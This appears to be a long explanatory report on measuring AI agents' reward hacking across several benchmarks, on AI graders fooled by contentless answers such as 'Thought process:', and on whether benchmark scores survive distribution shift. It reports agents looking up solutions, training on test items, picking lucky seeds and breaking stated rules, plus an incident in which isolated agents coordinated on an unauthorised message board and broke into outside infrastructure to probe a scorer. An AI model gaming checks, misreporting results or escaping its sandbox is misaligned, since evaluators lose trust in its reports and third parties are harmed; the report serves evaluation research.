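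Under the prompt that didn't mention cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). They cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%), which leaves a solve rate of 26.1%. Every model cheated except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no puzzles.

Hamin and Edelman's earlier audit at CAISI found only four cases on Cybench in which an agent had solved a puzzle with an answer from the web. Kouremetis and colleagues put this at about 0.3% of the logs. The later study covered newer models, gave them no instruction against cheating, and used a broader rule. It counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for that puzzle's solution, even if nobody could confirm that it had found one. Some of those agents may have searched, found nothing, and solved the puzzle themselves.

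The solve rate can also mislead, because it counts every cheated pass as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles under the neutral prompt, only 8 of them cleanly. When the prompt told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly, so it evidently could do most of this work and had taken the easier route. Where cheating is easy, the solve rate can therefore underestimate ability, while the pass rate overestimates it. The difference can be very large. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete grew about tenfold if cheated runs counted as successes.

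BAITBENCH, the set of prediction tasks with planted shortcuts, had the highest average rate of reward hacking among these studies. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each, and their AI judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task where agents could look up a user's or device's earlier values, and 72.5% on one where the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. On the remaining task, the labels were random, so no method could beat 50% without cheating, and the rate was 16.3%.

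These figures use a broad definition of reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if the submitted solution ended up relying on the flaw in the public test. The agents' basic instructions were to get the best score and not to use the test answers, but they didn't forbid averaging a device's values in the training data. A human analyst might do the same without meaning to cheat. The 57.1% is therefore better evidence of how often agents submit results that won't hold up on new data than of how often they break rules.

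A low rate can also mean that an agent did little work. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

### Why the newest rankings disagree

Phan and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, built CheatBench from tasks that are difficult to do honestly and that offer a way to cheat. In one, an agent competes against other contestants in a game to work out where a photograph was taken. The image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating. Nine of the ten categories work roughly like this. The tenth measures how far a chatbot shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion. The overall score is the plain average of all ten.

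Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with a reward-hacking test among its 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) puts five models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 0.7% and 9.5%. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives rates for individual models, based on 25 scenarios. Three models appear in both sets of results under the same version name:

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
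|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two on both tests, but the tests rank those two in opposite order. The largest difference is between OpenAI's Astra models. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench, while Fakti.bg reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate in its list. The later version may cheat less, but results from different tests can't establish that.

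For Opus 5.5, the gap between 11% and 4% could come largely from one very hard category, mathematical research, which makes up a tenth of one benchmark. Agents in this category must prove an open conjecture and can find a link to a claimed proof, and Opus 5.5 tried to cheat in 62% of the runs. Its rate was no higher than 20% in any other category, and it was zero in five. Without mathematics, its average would be about 5.6%, not far from Gray Swan's 4%.

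The counting rules may also matter. Phan and colleagues count an attempt even if it fails. Gray Swan describes reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses to get a favourable outcome without completing the task, which suggests that an exploit might count only if the agent benefits from it.

The same model can cheat at different rates under different prompts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of the Cybench puzzles when nobody had told it not to, and on 8.7% under the strictest prompt. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, where each task had clear rules, its rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Changing a single sentence can also make a difference. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues reworded a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players, instead of asking them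 to beat the best current chess algorithms. Agents could reasonably interpret the original wording as allowing them to use a chess program.

The harness can also affect how often a model cheats. Excluding questions about opinions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 tried to cheat in 41.6% of runs in Meta's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. The higher rate would move it from second-best in the ranking to near the bottom. The same change of harness hardly affected GPT-6 Astra, and Prasad and colleagues found no clear harness effect for the two models they tried. A buyer who plans to use a different harness from the one in a published ranking should probably repeat the test.

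### How much depends on the task?

Shi and colleagues analysed logs that include 91 runs of PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours to train a small language model for one of six benchmarks. They used an AI judge to find actions that broke a quoted rule, such as training on test items. They conclude that the task determines whether agents hack, while how they hack depends on the model running the agent.

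On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, 10 of 14 runs were flagged, compared with none of 15 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The models also hacked in different ways. In 22 of the 24 instances of hacking by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the agent wrote training data from test items. It typically looked at which test questions the small model got wrong, wrote training examples to cover them, and tested again. The two GPT models seldom touched the test data. In three of their four instances, they repeated the training with different random seeds and kept the best result.

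The summary slightly oversimplifies, because models differed in how often they hacked as well as in how they did it. On the tasks where any agent hacked, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1. Four instances are also very little evidence for describing the style of two models.

PostTrainBench's own auditors had ruled on 90 of the runs and found cheating in 11. Shi and colleagues flagged 10 of those 11, but they flagged 23 runs in total. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as cheating. The auditors looked only for test items in the training data and for forbidden models, while Shi and colleagues also counted picking lucky seeds and reporting scores from part of a test as scores on the whole. The cheating rate for the same runs is therefore roughly 12% or 25%, depending on which audit is used.

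METR's 2025 results also varied by task. Kouremetis and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in more than 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. An average across both mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included.

### Does it help to tell agents not to cheat?

Telling agents not to cheat sometimes helps a great deal. Kouremetis and colleagues tried two instructions on the Cybench puzzles. In the milder one, they told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or the solution elsewhere. In the stricter one, they listed forbidden actions, warned that someone was monitoring the run, and threatened automatic failure.

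| Prompt | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Milder | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Stricter | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The stricter prompt didn't reduce the number of honest passes, but eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating under it. In seven cases, an agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. Runs in which agents searched the web for the solution fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which they looked for it inside the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models looked there only under the stricter prompt. The prompt may have pushed some agents towards other methods, though with one run per puzzle, some of the change could be chance.

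The effect of telling agents not to cheat varies widely between tests. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions on ImpossibleBench cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. On BAITBENCH, a rule against leaked data, duplicates and similar shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 percentage points, though the margins of error overlap.

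One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can obey a ban on searching for solutions and still pass the puzzle, whereas obeying the rule in BAITBENCH meant accepting a worse public score. The instructions still named that score as the goal. The broad definition of hacking may also contribute, since an agent can try to follow the rule and still submit a solution that depends on the shortcut.

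Small trials of such instructions can mislead. Prasad and colleagues saw cheating in two of three early runs on PostTrainBench, and in none of the three runs after they added a request to log every experiment. But all of the BAITBENCH agents had a similar request, and most of them cheated in more than half of their runs. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request and 55.6% without).

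Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that companies can sometimes manage cheating with instructions such as "Do your own work". On CheatBench, short reminders like this often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. Phan and colleagues left such reminders out of the main test because people who give an agent ordinary work don't list every dishonest way to do it. A cheating rate measured under an explicit ban may therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

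### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero describes the results on this question as mixed, while noting that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Part of the difficulty is that a cheating rate combines two things:

cheating rate = chance of finding the opening × chance of taking it once found.

Suppose an older model finds 30% of the opportunities to cheat and exploits 80% of those it finds, while a newer model finds 90% and exploits 40%. The newer model is half as likely to cheat when it finds an opportunity, but it exploits 36% of all opportunities, compared with 24% for the older model.

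Phan and colleagues measured how often models found planted clues separately from how often they acted on them. On matched tasks, three newer models from OpenAI and Google found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on a larger share of those they found. This is the best evidence that cheating has increased with capability, but the increase doesn't hold for every task. In protein design, GPT-5 tried to cheat in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70%, while in creative writing the rate fell from 95% for GPT-5 to 35% for Astra.

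There is also good evidence that a model's capability doesn't determine how often it cheats. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had the highest success rates, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 19 of the 23 Cybench puzzles under the neutral prompt, but GPT-5.5 tried to cheat on 5 and Opus 4.8 on 15. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between capability and cheating across their 22 models, and they report that the UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend either. In CheatBench, the rate of attempted cheating dropped especially sharply between successive models, from 48.8% of runs for Claude Opus 5, excluding the questions about opinions, to about 11% for Opus 5.5.

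Developers can therefore reduce cheating without making models less capable. But if a better model cheats less on the same test, it may only have less reason to cheat because the tasks have become easy for it. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks that left the same exploits available, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus 4.5 could be chance on its own, but chance is very unlikely to explain increases in all 13 models.

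Opus 5.5's results on CheatBench fit this explanation, since most of its score came from trying to prove open conjectures. But the results could also be explained by Anthropic having successfully trained the model against more familiar kinds of cheating. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would need to give each new model tasks that are as hard for it as the old ones were for its predecessor.

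Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.8 looked up solutions to puzzles it could solve, presumably because looking them up was easier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards, agents seeking a better score went outside the test and broke into research infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets. Phan and colleagues note that OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

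An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. That proportion isn't comparable to the benchmark rates, which come from separate runs. These agents were sharing plans, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

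METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. If so, a check for stolen answers would have missed its main purpose. Benchmarks with planted clues would also measure this kind of behaviour poorly, because their designers decide in advance where agents can cheat and what counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues similarly say that a low score on their own test shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

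## Can an AI grader be trusted on unfamiliar answers?

Unit tests can't check whether medical advice or a legal argument is sound, so developers often use an AI grader for such work. The grader is either a reward model or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. It can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still approve nonsense.

### How AI graders arrive at a score

Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

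probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A 1-point lead then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a 3-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Some developers have another AI model make the comparisons, and the reward model then inherits that model's blind spots.

An AI judge needs no such training. Its prompt contains the question and the answer, often with a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. With a rubric, the score is the weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points and misses one worth 2 scores 80%.

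### Trivial answers that pass

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues showed that a program could win on automatic chat benchmarks by returning the same text to every question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. One of their training runs collapsed, and the model ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The AI judge marked these as correct, even though it had a reference answer for every question.

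They then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, as answers to questions from five datasets. They also measured how closely the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Trivial strings accepted, average | Highest rate for one string on one dataset |
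|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

The agreement check was unlikely to expose this flaw, because ordinary models hardly ever write such answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 maths answers from a small Qwen model for strings of this kind and found 19. At that rate, a sample of 500 answers has about a 5% chance of containing at least one.

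### How do the graders of 2026 fare?

Newer judges are not always safer. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 as judges on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 1.5% of the problems and accepted almost no other contentless answers, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

On ordinary answers, recent AI judges can come close to experts. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the items it graded and the majority of legal experts passed 67.7%, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.715. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a slightly higher kappa, 0.726, but it wrongly rejected more than three items for every one it wrongly accepted, so its average would be further from the experts'. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. When *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the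 judge, most models' scores fell. Their order stayed similar on one measure (a rank correlation of 0.91) but less so on another (0.66).

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model trained against it will learn to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against several judges, including one judge and a version of it that other researchers had trained further for grading. The further-trained version was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems the model exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original.

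The model's first exploit was best predicted by how often it wrote a string multiplied by how often the judge accepted that string. In a training step with 256 answers, a string that makes up 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards on average. A string with a 90% acceptance rate that makes up only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one. In all 12 main runs with an exploit, the model first exploited the string with the highest product of the two rates. That string also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs.

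Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings in the model's earlier training data. Without this, they saw no exploits within 300 steps. Their results are therefore better evidence about which flaw a model will find first than about how often a model finds one in ordinary training.

### Training against a medical rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two AI graders throughout a training run. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against rubrics of about 30 criteria each. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 unfamiliar medical questions with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded these answers, and Sonnet's grades served as the gold score, the reference for checking GPT-4o mini's. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so using it to grade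 every answer in training was too expensive.

Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't produce this pattern, because the two curves would still rise and fall together. Sonnet might have become harsher towards the style the model adopted, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out. But the answers also suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

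Their remedy is to hide part of the rubric during training. At each step the program drops a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. Tests still use the full rubric.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both answers still lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward, which should slow its spread. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

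| Criteria hidden | Medical, peak gold score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, peak gold score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and it barely changed the peak score on the medical questions. A developer who could get regular gold scores would have done about as well on those questions by stopping at the peak instead.

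The medical gain could also be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, a smaller model on the medical questions with half of the criteria hidden. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run with the full rubric. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

Random hiding is less effective when several criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria all require a clear structure and the program hides each with probability one half, it hides all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria as a block, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the gold score in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the later of two pairs of runs, and block hiding scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

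### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A fixed formula can have the same weakness as an AI judge. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for how lawyerly its responses looked. The formula compared the number of citations, legal terms and words in the responses with the starting model's, and weighted the three comparisons 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but didn't use it in training.

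The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward barely changed because wrong answers became rarer too. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, which averages +0.10. Afterwards it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, which averages +0.03. Even the true reward can stay flat despite serious damage if guessing and not answering earn nearly the same.

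The length limit may have cut off the answers. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the answer had to come last, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond what would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens until the responses filled the limit. Sahoo and Shenk, who trained only one model, couldn't tell whether the answers were cut off or the model had learned not to commit to one.

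### Repairing the grader

Developers can combine several graders and take a majority vote. If three graders each accept a bad answer 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts it 2.8% of the time. If all three accept the same bad answers, the rate stays at 10%. Optimisation favours these shared mistakes because an answer that only one grader overrates loses the vote. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024, cited by Yang and colleagues) concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

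Repeated votes from one judge are even less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted trivial strings fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

A separate monitor can share the grader's weakness. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect empty legal style, but it depended almost entirely on response length, which training was already increasing. By the end of training, the score was near its maximum for almost every response, whether right or wrong.

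Controls for length and style remove some of the incentive. For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk recommend putting the answer first and capping the reward for length below the token limit. Adding a small bonus for correct answers might not be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on their formula, while the model averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training, so the bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to match that average. These controls also work only on features that someone has thought to control, so the headings and placeholder lists in the medical study would have needed their own.

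A perturbation test looks for unknown weaknesses by changing an answer in a way that should have a known effect on the score. Gui and colleagues mention PRM-BiasBench, a 2025 test set on which fluent reasoning could keep a high reward even with corrupted steps. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an attacker model searches for answers that exploit AI-written rubrics, but a rubric that withstands this attacker might still fail against a better one.

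Changing the judge's prompt can help with the flaws that such tests reveal. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, the rate at which it accepted trivial strings fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions.

Retraining the judge can help more. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge accepted the ten trivial strings only 0.1% of the time and still agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90. But closing one loophole may leave others. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the string the model had exploited first, and the model exploited a different one 10 or 20 steps later.

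### Correcting the average with human labels

People can also check a small sample of the outputs to measure how far off the grader is. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this sample with the grader's verdicts on many more outputs.

Let Y be a person's verdict on an output (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and Ŷ the grader's. For any output, Y = Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ), so the average human verdict equals the average grader verdict plus the average difference between them. The grader can supply the first part cheaply, and people only have to supply the second:

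estimated pass rate = mean of Ŷ over all outputs + mean of (Y − Ŷ) over the labelled outputs.

If the labelled outputs are a random sample of those under evaluation, this estimate is right on average, however bad the grader is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance when n graded outputs and m labelled ones form separate samples, which amounts to

Var(Ŷ)/n + Var(Y − Ŷ)/m.

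The first term is small when n is large, so the precision depends mostly on how much the difference between person and grader varies.

Suppose a grader accepts 72% of 10,000 answers, and people label another 400 from the same system. The table compares a good grader with one that the system has learned to exploit:

| | Good grader | Exploited grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts, person rejects | 12 | 120 |
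| Person accepts, grader rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Mean of human minus grader | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Estimated pass rate | 71% | 44% |
| 95% margin of error | ±2.4 points | ±4.9 points |
| Margin using only the 400 human labels | ±4.4 points | ±4.9 points |

With the good grader, 400 labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,400 labels alone. The exploited grader adds no precision, but the correction still removes its 28-point bias.

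The labels have to come from the outputs under evaluation, because the grader's bias can change as a system learns to exploit it. In the medical run, which used Sonnet in place of human judges, the gap between the two judges was 29 points early on. Subtracting those 29 points from the final score of 72% would give 43%, but the gold score was about 28%. The margin of error would not reflect this discrepancy, because it covers only sampling error.

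A correction for a grader's errors on one system may not suit another. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using AI systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 graded the same runs. Haiku's estimate of the attack success rate was 7.0 points lower than GPT-5.5's for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 23.6 points higher for Llama 3.2. As a result, the gap between the two systems' attack success rates was 40.1 points under Haiku's grading and 9.5 under GPT-5.5's. Comparing systems therefore requires a labelled sample from each.

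Evaluators should also decide how to draw these samples before they see any results. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume this, although newer ones let evaluators choose further comparisons as results come in.

The correction also carries over any mistakes the labellers make. The legal model's responses named the case "Boxx v. Long" five times, and a labeller who didn't look it up could easily take it for a real precedent.

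The correction also doesn't fix the grader's individual verdicts. Subtracting 0.28 from every score leaves the answers in the same order, so training or best-of-n sampling on the corrected scores would still favour the same overrated answers.

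## Does a good score survive a change of inputs?

With enough human labels, an evaluator can measure how well a system does on a test, but a hospital or software company cares about performance on its own inputs. It needs to know whether the score carries over, so that a system with 90% on the test also gets about 90% in use, or whether the ranking does, so that the better of two systems on the test is also better in use. The ranking is enough for choosing between products, but deciding whether any of them is good enough requires the score.

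### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set for it. They took 10,000 images from Flickr, the original source, and hired crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of classifiers on both sets.

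| Classifier | Original test | New test | Rank on original | Rank on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy typically dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points and the ranking again stayed nearly the same.

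When Recht and colleagues tested models on new images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, each extra point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it came with about 1.7. This suggests that the drop in scores was not due to years of tuning models to the original test images, since the latest models had the most tuning behind them and should then have lost the most. The drop was also too large to be chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, though their check would have missed any tuning that inflated all the scores equally.

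The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the original test. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object, then chose new images with a similar spread of agreement to the old ones. Average accuracy on this matched set was 11.8 points lower than on the original test, but when they took only the images with the most agreement, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

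In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in how Recht and colleagues matched Flickr images to ImageNet's. The paper explains the flaw with two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that landed heads each time, their record matches the first pile's, but they will still land heads only half the time. The same effect, known as the winner's curse, occurred with the images. Recht and colleagues had about ten ratings per image, so some Flickr images matched ImageNet's by luck and were less clear than they seemed.

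With 40 fresh ratings per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from images that are harder for the models, though not necessarily for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues saw no significant drop in human accuracy, even on the new images that were hardest for the models.

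### Why old and new scores often fall on a line

The order might survive because classifiers mostly struggle with the same images. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model that they don't claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so equal skill and difficulty give 50% and a lead of 1 gives 84%. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

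accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²)).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to an accuracy puts it on the probit scale, where it increases linearly with skill. The same skill determines a classifier's score on both tests, so plotting one score against the other also gives a straight line, and the classifiers keep the same ranking. If the new test differs only in average difficulty, every classifier's score falls by the same amount on this scale. The ImageNet results come close to this. PNASNet fell by 0.36, AlexNet by 0.31 and Fisher vectors by 0.32, despite very different original accuracies.

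In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, with an R² of 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that were not.

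Miller and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which the line holds when the change in the inputs is unrelated to the differences between classifiers. An image contains thousands of numbers, and a random change to all of them will barely alter the combination that any one classifier uses. The line can fail if someone designs the change to make specific models perform worse, or if some models have trained on data that prepares them for it.

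The correlation between models' accuracy on the original inputs and on the changed ones can also fail if the change adds variation that some models are much more sensitive to than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

### When the better score predicts the worse result

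Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue from breast cancer patients, and a classifier must decide whether each image contains tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

A misleading cue can produce that range, as with the pneumonia classifier, but a single skill can't. If models differ mainly in how much they rely on such a cue, those that score higher at familiar hospitals score lower at a new one.

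Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this reversal on Camelyon17 and, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks for between one and ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, those that did slightly better at the familiar hospitals usually did worse at the new one. The pattern vanished when the researchers plotted only the ten-pass versions of all the networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals by comparing too narrow a selection of models.

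The tests may be too narrow as well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show a line because they contain no change that makes a cue harmful. If they are right, a neat line would mean that the test was mild and wouldn't show that the models were robust.

An average can also hide a reversal. Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on 45% of the new items and loses by 4 points on the rest. Model A still leads by about 3 points overall. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of items on which models with higher old scores tended to have lower new ones. Some groups contained more than half of the new items. A search like this will find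 some reversals by chance, but groups that large, whose items also share recognisable content, are hard to attribute to chance.

How far the inputs move also matters. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned models on old data and checked whether the gains carried over. The gains carried over under a mild change, but the correlation was only 0.04 under a severe one, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The models' margins of error, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only 40–75% of the time on average, depending on the method.

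### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources. Training favours a misleading cue because the cue raises the test score, but when underspecified models all score the same, which one training produces can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

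D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 classifier that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do best on the pixelated images. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed's effect depended on how the images were changed.

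They repeated the experiment with ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk almost equally well on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the extra variation between copies was larger than chance would readily explain.

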